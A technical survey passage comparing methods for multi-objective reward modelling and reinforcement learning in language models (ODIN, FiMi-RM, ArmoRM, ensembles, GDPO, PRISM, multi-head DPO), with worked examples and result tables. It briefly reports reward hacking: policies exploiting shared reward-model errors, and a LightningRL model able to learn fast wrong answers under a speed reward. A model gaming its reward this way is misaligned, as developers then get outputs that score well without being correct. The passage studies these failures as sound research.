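- **Orthogonality loss.** This is |W_Q·W_L|, which is zero when the heads read perpendicular directions in z.

The total loss is the ranking loss, plus λ_L times the length loss for the chosen and rejected answers, plus λ_O times the orthogonality loss. Both coefficients are 1 in the main experiments. Training could satisfy the added terms by setting all the quality head's weights to zero, so the designers normalise the weights to prevent this. After training, they discard the length head and use only r_Q for reinforcement learning.

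The extra output doesn't separate anything by itself. Suppose z has two features, content and length, which are uncorrelated and vary equally, and the ranking loss favours a total score of content + 0.5·length. The heads could divide that total in many ways. Leaving out the normalisation, two of them compare as follows:

| | Even split | Clean split |
|---|---|---|
| Quality head | 0.5·content + 0.25·length | content |
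| Length head | 0.5·content + 0.25·length | 0.5·length |
| Total | content + 0.5·length | content + 0.5·length |
| Length loss | 0 | −1 |
| Orthogonality loss | 0.31 | 0 |

The ranking loss depends only on the total reward, so it is the same for both splits. With the even split, discarding the length head would leave the relative weight on length unchanged. The ranking loss also gives W_Q and W_L identical gradients, so plain gradient descent would preserve whatever difference the heads had at random initialisation. Only the added terms make one head measure quality and the other length, and those terms are penalties with fixed coefficients.

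*ODIN* suggests that two heads should also have more capacity than one. But the sum of two linear functions of the same features is a single linear function, so the heads' combined output can't represent anything that one head couldn't.

The length head may still help during training. If a developer trained an ordinary one-headed model with the penalty |ρ(r, L)|, the ranking loss would push the score towards length whenever raters had picked an answer just for being long, and the penalty would push it back. In ODIN, the length head can account for those choices, which leaves the quality head to explain the others. Statisticians include a nuisance variable in a regression for the same reason. Since the length of every answer is known, adding a·L to the score inside the ranking loss, with one learned number a, might do the same job without a full head. The experiments include neither of these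 simpler versions, so they can't show how much the second head contributes.

### How well ODIN worked

The designers trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on about 22,000 examples from the OpenAssistant dataset. ODIN's quality score had a correlation of −0.03 with length, and its accuracy on held-out pairs was 69.2 per cent, against 70.1 per cent for the ordinary model. The split by length is more revealing:

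| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer answer won | Accuracy when the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the orthogonality loss | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The gap narrowed from 47.5 points to 37, and ODIN still did worse than chance when people had preferred the shorter answer. Part of the gap may be legitimate, since a longer answer is often more complete. But a model can still favor length when the correlation between length and score is near zero, because *ODIN* computes it over a batch of answers to many prompts. Suppose the answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 tokens and score 1 and 2, while the answers to another have 300 and 400 tokens and score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation across all four is zero, yet the longer answer scores one point higher on both prompts. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes this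 correlation without affecting the ranking loss, so a model could in principle reduce the length loss without becoming less biased.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, got a similar result when they retested another method, a published correction that estimates the effect of length after training and subtracts it. On a set of general instructions, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, all four of the newer reward models preferred shorter answers after the correction, and in three the correlation with length was stronger than before.

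The policies trained with ODIN are better evidence than its correlations. Its designers trained many policies under different settings and plotted GPT-4's preference for each one against its average length. This is fairer than comparing one run of each method, because GPT-4 also favours long answers. The length penalty, which subtracted a constant for each token, improved on the ordinary reward, and ODIN did better than the penalty under both PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, ODIN also beat ordinary reward models that were tuned with a larger search over penalties and other settings. Eight students preferred ODIN's answers to answers of similar length from the length-penalty policies.

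This supports correcting the reward model over subtracting a fixed amount per token during reinforcement learning. It doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, because ODIN also applied its penalties earlier, while the reward model was learning its features.

### A bias that bends

Both ODIN's correlation term and a per-token penalty treat the effect of length as linear. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measured the shape of this effect. They trained an ordinary reward model, then trained a small network to predict its scores from answer length alone. Scores rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then leveled off and in some cases fell slightly.

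A linear correction of such a curve leaves a bias behind. Suppose an answer gains 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that:

| Length in tokens | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for length | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Left after removing the best-fitting line | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The remaining scores have zero linear correlation with length, but they are higher for answers of 100 tokens than for shorter or longer ones. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues used ODIN to pick answers, it mainly shifted the choice from very long answers to medium ones.

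Their own method, FiMi-RM, alternates between two steps. The small network first fits the current relation between length and reward. The reward model then trains on the ranking loss plus |ρ(r, r̂)|, where r̂ is the small network's prediction. The penalty is still a linear correlation, but with a curve that follows the shape of the bias. They tested the reward models by using them to pick the best of eight answers and to relabel preference pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO). The win rates below are against the starting model, judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for length. All figures are for Qwen2.5-7B.

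| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer won | Accuracy, shorter answer won | Win rate, best of eight | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 58.9% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 62.2% |

ODIN beat the length penalty here and in both tests on a second model, Gemma2-9B, but by no more than 2.2 points. FiMi-RM, whose reward model has only one output, did better than either on both models, so the shape of the penalty seems to have mattered more than the second head. A two-headed model with the curved penalty would test this directly. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, a 2025 paper, mentions another replacement for linear correlation, a penalty based on the distance between whole distributions.

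### What happens after length is removed

Correcting a reward model for length bias can give it the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. An older model rewarded padding. Several newer models, trained on data selected to avoid length bias, often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

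Fein and colleagues corrected both faults without retraining or adding a head. They found the direction p in the trunk's output that separates padded answers from concise ones, and removed it from each output h:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

With a probe built for general instructions, this reduced the average size of the correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04. The same operation failed for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly, the five models endorsed it between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. These results suggest that the trunk represents bad and useful agreement along overlapping directions. If so, a linear head for sycophancy would have the same problem.

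Penalising length can also push the policy towards a different fault. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, using four random seeds for each. At the highest penalty, average answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model expressed more confidence and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. The model probably expressed more confidence because hedging takes words and reward models already score it poorly.

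Discarding a length head could have the same side effect, since it also removes length from the reward and leaves the other biases in place. ODIN's policies did slightly better than their starting model on TruthfulQA, but that was a multiple-choice test, and this kind of test had failed to detect the damage in the Llama experiment. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that measured the trained policy's confidence.

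### Nineteen heads and a gate

Other reward models have a head for each of many qualities and keep all the heads. They need richer data than a single preference per pair of answers. For *HelpSteer* (2023), trained annotators rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (2024) uses scales from 0 to 4, and *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) lists the HelpSteer2 dataset as having 10,679 prompts with two answers each.

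Ratings contain information that a preference discards. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same preference label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Their reward model, ArmoRM, has 19 heads trained on ratings from eight datasets. They built it in four steps:

1. They took a Llama-3 8B reward model already trained on ordinary preferences, removed its output layer and froze the trunk.
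2. They fitted a linear head to each kind of rating by least squares.
3. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, r_i′ = r_i − λ_i·r_verbose, choosing λ_i so that the result had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.
4. They trained a small network, called a gate, to read the prompt and output 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The final reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

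If fixed weights replaced the gate, a single head could produce the same final score, because a weighted sum of linear heads on a frozen trunk is itself a linear head. When every answer has all the ratings, as in *HelpSteer*, fitting the heads separately by least squares and then taking their weighted sum gives the same result as fitting one head to the weighted sum of the ratings. Separate heads help when datasets rate different qualities, because each head can train on whatever ratings exist for its quality. They can also make a difference if training them also updates the trunk, as any second objective can.

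The gate changes the weights from prompt to prompt. It can give safety a large weight when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and a small one when the prompt is a mathematics problem. For any one prompt, though, the reward is still a fixed weighted sum of the heads' scores.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0 and the single-score model that supplied its trunk scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chat (65.1 to 76.8), while safety rose from 87.8 to 92.2 and ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. ArmoRM nearly matched a 340-billion-parameter model trained on *HelpSteer2*, which scored 89.3. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the heads and the gate, but ArmoRM was also trained on the ratings, and its gate on ten preference datasets. They didn't report results for a single head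 trained on the same data, or for the 19 heads with fixed weights. RewardBench measures how well a model ranks existing answers, so the gain doesn't show that a policy trained on ArmoRM would behave better.

Separate scores make the reward easier to inspect and reweight, as separate value heads do. *reward-lens* (2026) also examines the trunk, measuring how far through its layers half of the final score difference between two answers has appeared. In a single-score model, this happened about 90 per cent of the way through. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier on average and varied much more between pairs of answers. The paper attributes this to the multi-objective design, but ArmoRM's trunk was frozen before the heads were added, so they can't have changed it. The difference must come from how the heads and gate use the trunk's activations, or from differences between the two underlying models.

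Later work doesn't always use heads to keep the qualities separate. *Steerable Pluralism* prompts a language model with a few examples to score each attribute, then compares the answers with a chosen target profile. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs with more architectural separation, which use whole expert subnetworks for different kinds of prompt and generally need more computing resources to run.

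### Errors that heads and models share

Several scores offer little protection if they're all wrong about the same answers. Wang and colleagues corrected ArmoRM's heads for verbosity because most of the 19 scores were highly correlated with it. The correlation could come from the shared trunk, from raters who like long answers, or from long answers that really are better, but adding more heads of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

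The same problem limits ensembles, which average several models' estimates of one quality. If each model's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation c, the error of an average of n models has variance c + (1 − c)/n. For five models, the variance is 0.2 when their errors are independent and 0.84 when c = 0.8.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, investigated where shared errors come from. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in random seed, then made five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. They disagreed much more about answers that were selected for high scores or written by a model trained to get them. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

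Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers, so ensembles of five models from different runs worked better than ensembles from one run. Both worked better than a single model, but some faults remained in every ensemble. Policies trained for factual summaries made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts.

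Eisenstein and colleagues also had to change the training loss before they could combine the scores with a median or a minimum. Preference losses don't fix a zero point, so the models' scores aren't comparable. If one model scores two answers 5 and 6 and another scores them 2 and 1, the minimum is the second model's score for both answers. To fix the zero point, they added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a total of zero. A developer who takes the minimum of a helpfulness head and a harm head would need to fix their zero points too.

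Heads on one trunk have more in common than the members of any of these ensembles, because they share features as well as pretraining. *UMM-RM* summarises a comparison in which ensembles resisted exploitation better when each member had its own small set of added parameters than when the members were linear heads. Separate networks may still share errors if they start from the same pretrained model, as the helpfulness and safety models in *Llama 2* did.

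Different pretraining doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested came from several model families and training pipelines, yet all five preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, so averaging their scores would preserve that bias. Their length biases pointed in different directions, so averaging could partly cancel them.

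## Separate rewards and separate policies in language-model training

A developer with several separate scores for each reply has to turn them into an update to the model. The developer can add the scores directly or put them on a common scale first. Both methods use the same network, so comparing them tests only the combination rule. A third option is to train a separate policy for each score and combine the policies when generating text.

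### Adding rewards before comparing replies

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, works without a value function. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and gives reply j the advantage

A_j = (r_j − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where r_j is the reply's reward. With several rewards, developers usually add them first, so r_j is the total.

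*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding rewards together before normalizing them can hide differences between replies. In a group of two replies with two rewards, each 0 or 1, suppose the first reply earns neither reward. If the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same, because doubling the gap also doubles the standard deviation. A reply that is both correct and well formatted therefore gets no more encouragement than a reply with only one of these qualities.

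Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also cancel a penalty's coefficient. Suppose all replies in a group are equally helpful and differ only in harm, and the reward is helpfulness minus c times harm. Subtracting the mean removes the helpfulness score, and dividing by the standard deviation removes c, so c = 0.01 and c = 100 give the same update. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this problem with agents that earned an extra reward for prediction. Varying the coefficient over a tenfold range made no consistent difference, and training collapsed at every setting. The coefficient affects the update only when another reward accounts for enough of the variation within the group.

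*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) identifies a further problem when rewards conflict. One reply might score 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.81 for safety, while another scores 0.80 and 0.20. Noise could easily account for the gap between their totals of 1.01 and 1.00, but GRPO turns it into advantages of +0.71 and −0.71.

### Normalising each reward first

Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, proposed Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) in January 2026. It applies the advantage formula to each reward separately and adds the results. It then rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts, so adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. The network, the reward scores and the rest of the algorithm stay the same.

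Before the batch rescaling, a reply that earns one reward when the other reply earns none now has an advantage of +0.71, and a reply that earns both has +1.41. In the example with nearly equal totals, both replies get zero because their two normalised scores cancel. A coefficient also keeps its effect, because the developer applies it after the division. With a weight of 0.01 on harm, two equally helpful replies that differ in harm would get advantages of ±0.007.

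GDPO doesn't separate every tie. Liu and colleagues give the example of three replies that each earn one of two rewards, where the first two earn reward A and the third earns reward B. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three replies an advantage of zero, although they write that the advantages would be non-zero. Each reply's score for B is 1 minus its score for A, so the normalised scores are opposites and add up to zero.

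The method separates replies that have the same total reward but earned it from different rewards, if one reward varies more than the other within the group. Suppose a group of four contains one correct reply in the wrong format, two wrong replies in the right format, and one wrong reply in the wrong format.

| Reply | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong format | 0.50 | 0.63 |
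| Wrong, right format (two replies) | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Wrong, wrong format | −1.50 | −1.37 |

Within one group, GDPO is therefore a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is 1 divided by that reward's standard deviation. The correct reply does better here only because correctness varied less than format. GDPO would have favoured format if the group had contained two correct replies in the wrong format, one wrong reply in the right format and one wrong reply in the wrong format.

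Because these weights depend on how often the policy succeeds, GDPO also changes what training maximises. Let p be the probability that a reply earns a reward of 0 or 1. In a large group the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so training follows the gradient of p divided by this quantity, which is the gradient of 2·arcsin √p. For any one prompt, adding first pushes the policy towards a higher sum of success rates, while GDPO pushes it towards a higher sum of these curved functions. The two can disagree:

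| Style of reply | Correct | Within the length limit | Sum of rates | Sum of 2·arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 50% | 100% | 1.50 | 4.71 |
| Fuller | 60% | 92% | 1.52 | 4.34 |

Training on the plain sum would move a policy towards the fuller style. With large groups, GDPO would move a policy with any mixture of the two styles towards the terse one, losing ten points of correctness to gain the last eight points of compliance with the limit. GDPO therefore combines the rewards by a different rule, as well as scoring replies more finely.

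### Experiments with GDPO

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. A format reward was 0 or 1, and a correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. They also tested a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. These are averages over five runs for the model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Method | Tool-call accuracy | Correct format |
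|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

With 3 billion parameters, GDPO's lead over GRPO was 1.67 points on accuracy and 0.59 on format.

The version without the division also distinguishes totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1, but it never learned the format, so preserving that distinction is not enough. A likelier explanation is that the correctness reward can outweigh the format reward because its range is six times as wide. Ordinary GRPO avoids this in groups where every reply is equally correct, because the division then enlarges the differences in format. If scale is the main problem, a larger fixed weight on format might give some of GDPO's benefit, but the tool-calling experiment didn't test this.

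The next experiment used mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five tests, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, less accurate in 4 and tied in 1. It kept more replies within the limit in all 15. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, training with either method greatly shortened all three models' replies but made the models less accurate.

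Liu and colleagues also changed the length reward so that only correct replies could earn it. This is the same as multiplying the two scores, the rule that OpenAI used for helpfulness and safety. The results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME allow the two changes to be compared:

| Method | Length reward for any short reply | Length reward only for correct short replies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2% correct, 2.1% too long | 53.3% correct, 29.2% too long |
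| GDPO | 53.1% correct, 0.2% too long | 57.7% correct, 12.3% too long |

Compared with GRPO, the new length reward alone raised accuracy by 3.1 points and separate normalisation alone raised it by 2.9, but the new reward also led to many more overlong replies. Making both changes raised accuracy by 7.5 points, to slightly above the untrained model's 55.4 per cent. Reducing the weight on the original length reward was less useful. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 had little effect on the share of overlong replies, and only 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

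In a coding experiment with three rewards, GDPO mostly improved the secondary objectives. On one test, CodeContests, programs from both methods passed 65.6 per cent of test cases, but GDPO reduced overlong replies from 19.3 to 15.8 per cent and programs with errors from 3.9 to 2.5 per cent.

Other groups have since found benefits from the same change. *Two is better than one* (2026) tests the effect of the order of operations alone on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy stayed at its peak when each reward was normalised before the rewards were added, but peaked early and then gradually fell when they were added first. In *BalCapRL* (2026), Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple trained image-captioning models with continuous rewards for correctness, completeness and language, and reported that GDPO did better than GRPO.

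By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026) records four attempts to normalise several rewards separately, none of which beat a baseline that made secondary rewards depend on correctness. It attributes this to the extra rewards diluting the correctness signal. The results are weak evidence against GDPO, because one run ran out of memory, another crashed or became unstable, and the variants also changed the rewards. They do agree with Liu and colleagues' finding that making an easy reward conditional on a hard one can help.

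### When a reward barely varies

Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the remaining variation. Suppose 8 of 16 replies are correct, and only one reply, a correct one, breaks the required format. Under GDPO, that reply gets +0.97 for correctness and −3.75 for format, a total of −2.78. A wrong reply in the right format gets −0.97 and +0.25, a total of −0.72. Training therefore discourages the correct but misformatted reply much more strongly than the wrong one. If the rewards were added before normalization, the two replies would tie.

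A developer could want this strong a correction for a serious failure, for example if the one reply in 16 contained instructions for a weapon. But the division gives a trivial difference as much weight as an important one. If a learned reward model gives two replies scores of 0.500 and 0.501, GDPO turns them into −0.71 and +0.71, the same values it would give scores of 0 and 1.

Implementations often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by almost zero. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* relies on this to handle rewards that are nearly identical. The constant helps only if it is large compared with the noise. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* gives a default of 0.000001. Rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 have a standard deviation of about 0.0007, so adding that constant would make almost no difference.

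*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for GRPO with one reward, the error in the estimated gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. If the variance falls to a quarter, the bound rises fourfold, all else equal. GDPO applies GRPO's division by the standard deviation to each reward separately, so any reward with little real variation can add noise. Adding the rewards before dividing offers some protection, because a difference of 0.001 in one reward stays small beside a difference of 1 in another.

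That protection disappears when the larger reward is constant. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models that generate several tokens at once, with one reward for accuracy and another for speed. Normalising the rewards separately made training steadier, but if every reply in a group was wrong, only speed distinguished them, so the model could learn to produce wrong answers quickly. The researchers therefore discarded any prompt that produced no correct reply or too little variation in speed.

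A reward can also keep its influence after the model has nearly mastered it. To reduce this influence, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) multiply each reward's weight by (1 − s)^γ in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, where s is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 1, the multiplier is 0.05 for a format reward averaging 0.95 and 0.6 for a correctness reward averaging 0.4. Their method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics tests, though each setting had only one training run.

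This remedy could be dangerous for a harm objective. An assistant that replies safely 99 per cent of the time would have its safety weight cut to a hundredth, even though its remaining failures might matter most. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't require the model to preserve what it has already learned. A constraint on harm would impose that requirement more directly.

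### One policy for each reward

A developer can train a separate policy for each reward and combine the policies afterwards, instead of combining the rewards during training. Ramé and colleagues proposed an early version of this method, called rewarded soups, in 2023. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the same starting model on each reward, then averages the copies' parameters. Changing the weights in this average changes the trade-off between rewards without further training.

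In *Beyond One-Preference-for-All*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) extend direct preference optimisation (DPO) to several objectives with a method called MODPO. It trains a model on preferences for one objective and adjusts for the rewards on the others. They prove that its ideal solution is the policy that maximises a fixed weighted sum of rewards minus the usual drift penalty. Each set of weights needs its own trained model, however.

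*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a method that keeps several policies during training and use. It has one policy for each reward and another that learns what failures look like. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. To write each token, PRISM adds the reward policies' logits with positive weights and subtracts a multiple of the failure policy's logits.

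The policies share one language model, but each has its own learned prefix, a short sequence of adjustable numbers that the model processes with the prompt and that changes how it behaves. A stop-gradient prevents the failure policy from updating the shared model, so it trains only its own prefix. The reward policies all update the shared parameters, so their gradients can still conflict there, which is the problem gradient surgery is meant to solve.

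### Why the ideal policy is the same

PRISM's mathematics starts from an ordinary combined objective. Let μ be the current model, R_k the rewards, α_k their weights, and ψ a penalty that is high whenever any reward is low. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

E_π[Σ_k α_k R_k − γψ] − (1/η)·KL(π, μ)

where γ is the penalty's coefficient and the KL term is the usual drift penalty. A larger η allows larger changes. The weights must satisfy Σ_k α_k − γ = 1.

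Let S be the combined score Σ_k α_k R_k − γψ, and let π* be the policy that gives each reply a probability proportional to μ·exp(ηS). The objective then equals a constant minus (1/η)·KL(π, π*). KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so π* is the unique best policy.

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Because the weights add up to 1 after subtracting γ, μ can also be split into factors, with μ = μ^(Σα_k) / μ^γ. Putting each factor of μ with its matching exponential gives

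π* ∝ Π_k [μ·exp(ηR_k)]^α_k / [μ·exp(ηψ)]^γ

where ∝ means "proportional to" and Π means that the factors are multiplied. Each bracket is itself the best policy for a single score, apart from a scaling constant. With π_k for the best policy on reward k and π_fail for the best policy on ψ,

π* ∝ Π_k π_k^α_k / π_fail^γ

Suppose an assistant can give full instructions, partial help or a refusal, and initially chooses each a third of the time. The helpfulness rewards for these responses are 2, 1 and 0, and the safety rewards are 0, 2 and 2. Let ψ be the negative of the lower of the two rewards, with η = 1, γ = 0.2 and both reward weights equal to 0.6.

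| Reply | Helpfulness policy | Safety policy | Failure policy | Combined score S | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 66.5% | 6.3% | 42.2% | 1.2 | 23.7% |
| Partial help | 24.5% | 46.8% | 15.5% | 2.0 | 52.7% |
| Refusal | 9.0% | 46.8% | 42.2% | 1.2 | 23.7% |

Combining the three policies gives the same last column as training a single policy perfectly on S. The failure policy helps because it favors replies that do badly on at least one reward, and the combination steers away from those replies. A developer could get the same ideal result with one policy by adding −γψ to its reward. Any advantage for PRISM must therefore come from how well training approximates that ideal.

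PRISM also departs from this ideal in several ways. The identity applies to whole replies, but PRISM combines probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a helpfulness policy and a safety policy both choose a detailed opening half the time and a brief one otherwise. After the brief opening, both give the same reply. After the detailed opening, the helpfulness policy finishes the instructions 99 per cent of the time, and the safety policy refuses 99 per cent of the time. With weights of one half each, combining token by token gives the detailed opening a probability of 50 per cent, the same as under each policy. Combining whole replies gives it only 17 per cent, because the two policies assign very different probabilities to what follows it.

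Separate value heads have the same error when each is trained as if the system will next take the action that head scores highest. PRISM may reduce this error by training all the policies on replies sampled from their combination. When Liang and colleagues sampled replies from each policy separately, strict tool-call accuracy fell from 36.20 to 34.59 per cent.

The identity also describes one round of improvement around a fixed μ. In practice, PRISM repeatedly replaces μ with its latest combined policy, which depends on the weights chosen for training. A developer who changes the weights later may therefore not get the policy that training with the new weights would have produced.

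### PRISM's results

Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with GDPO and two versions of GRPO, one that adds the rewards and one that multiplies them. Their overall score for science questions averages three measures across two tests: the percentage of replies with the right format, with the right answer, and with both. The table also lists the average accuracy on the two tests for PRISM and the most accurate baseline.

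| Model | Best baseline, overall | PRISM, overall | Best baseline, accuracy | PRISM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 44.96 | 62.73 | 49.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.30 | 71.34 | 52.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.71 | 69.31 | 56.7% | 58.0% |

PRISM's overall score of 71.34 appears to contain an arithmetic error. Its three component scores on GPQA, the harder test, are 87.95, 29.24 and 25.67. These average 47.62, but the published average is 58.45. Correcting the average lowers the overall score to 65.93 and reduces PRISM's lead from 8.04 points to 2.63.

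Most of PRISM's 17.77-point lead on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B came from format. On GPQA, PRISM used the required format in 81.25 per cent of replies, compared with 27.68 per cent for the best baseline. Its accuracy on the four-choice questions was 33.04 per cent, compared with 30.80 per cent for the baseline. PRISM was clearly better at satisfying both rewards together, but only slightly better at answering the questions correctly.

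The tool-calling results were closer. PRISM scored 95.23 per cent on format, against 93.81 for GDPO. It also led on the benchmark's own accuracy measure, by 53.46 per cent to 52.13. GDPO was slightly ahead on a stricter measure, by 36.38 per cent to 36.20.

For helpfulness and harmlessness, PRISM had the highest average score on all three test sets, by 0.15, 0.12 and 0.04 points. On the Alpaca test set, it scored 3.17 for helpfulness and 3.65 for harmlessness, compared with 3.03 and 3.49 for the best baseline. Better scores on both suggest that PRISM didn't just trade one for the other. However, the helpfulness and cost models that scored the replies also supplied the training rewards, so the gains might not hold up with human judges.

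The most relevant ablation replaced the separate reward policies with one shared policy and kept the failure policy.

| Version | Correct format | Strict accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 95.23% | 36.20% | 53.46% |
| One shared reward policy | 94.03% | 34.38% | 52.56% |
| No failure policy | 94.86% | 34.75% | 52.84% |

This suggests a small benefit from separate reward policies. But Liang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences of one or two points could be partly due to chance. Removing the failure policy had a similar effect, so PRISM's gains over the baselines can't all come from having one policy per reward.

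Separate policies also use more computation. With three rewards, PRISM runs four copies of each partial reply through the model, one for each prefix. Liang and colleagues process the copies in parallel, so the average time per reply rose only from 2.01 to 2.12 seconds on eight powerful processors. Peak memory stayed at 63.74 GB, but they acknowledge that memory and computation grow with the number of policies. A busy service would have less spare capacity for the extra work.

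The baselines did not have the same computing budget as PRISM. In a test with three rewards, PRISM came close to its best performance after about 3,000 steps, while the others needed more than 6,000. If each of PRISM's four policies takes about as much compute to run as a single policy, 3,000 of its steps take roughly twice as much compute as 6,000 baseline steps. The baselines sampled only four replies per prompt, and could have used the extra compute to sample more, which would have given them better estimates of the advantages.

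PRISM lets a developer adjust a trained system by changing the weights of its reward policies. In one test, Liang and colleagues gave one of three policies (correctness, format or length) a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Favoring correctness gave the highest tool-call accuracy, and favoring format gave the highest format score. When asked to buy cinema tickets, the system called the purchasing tool if correctness had the largest weight, but looked up showing times if format or length did.

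All these experiments used models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters and at most three rewards. PRISM's lead on science questions was smallest for the largest model, but two sizes from the same family are too few to establish a trend.

### Separate output heads on one model

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing actual separate heads in a language model's policy. The model has one trunk and a language-modelling head for each objective. All the heads start as copies of the original head with small random changes. Each head learns from the preference pairs for its objective through the DPO loss, while the trunk learns from an equally weighted sum of all the losses. When using the model, the developer can select one head or take a weighted average of the heads' logits.

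Once the averaging weights are fixed, the averaged model is an ordinary model with one head. Because the heads are linear, like ArmoRM's, and share a trunk, averaging their parameters gives exactly the same result as averaging their logits, so the developer can do it once and discard the original heads. Rewarded soups rely on an approximate version of this for the whole network, where averaging the parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging the logits if fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly. Separate heads can therefore help during training or allow later adjustment, but at any one setting they don't let the policy do anything a single head couldn't.

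Shen and colleagues compared the heads with three alternatives. Single-head DPO pools the preference pairs for all objectives. DPO soup averages the parameters of separately trained models. MODPO trains one model on a fixed weighted sum. The table gives scores from learned reward models for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns come from another comparison, which used only data where the helpfulness and honesty preferences disagreed.

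| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness, conflicting data | Honesty, conflicting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| Single-head DPO | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| DPO soup | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| Separate heads, averaged | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.612 | 0.353 |

Separate heads did best on the full data, but on the conflicting data they were only about level with MODPO and DPO soup. Pooling the pairs failed badly on the conflicting data. When the same pair has contradictory labels, the pooled DPO loss is lowest if the model prefers neither reply, so the model learns nothing useful about either objective. The deployed model's single head didn't cause the failure, since MODPO also has one.

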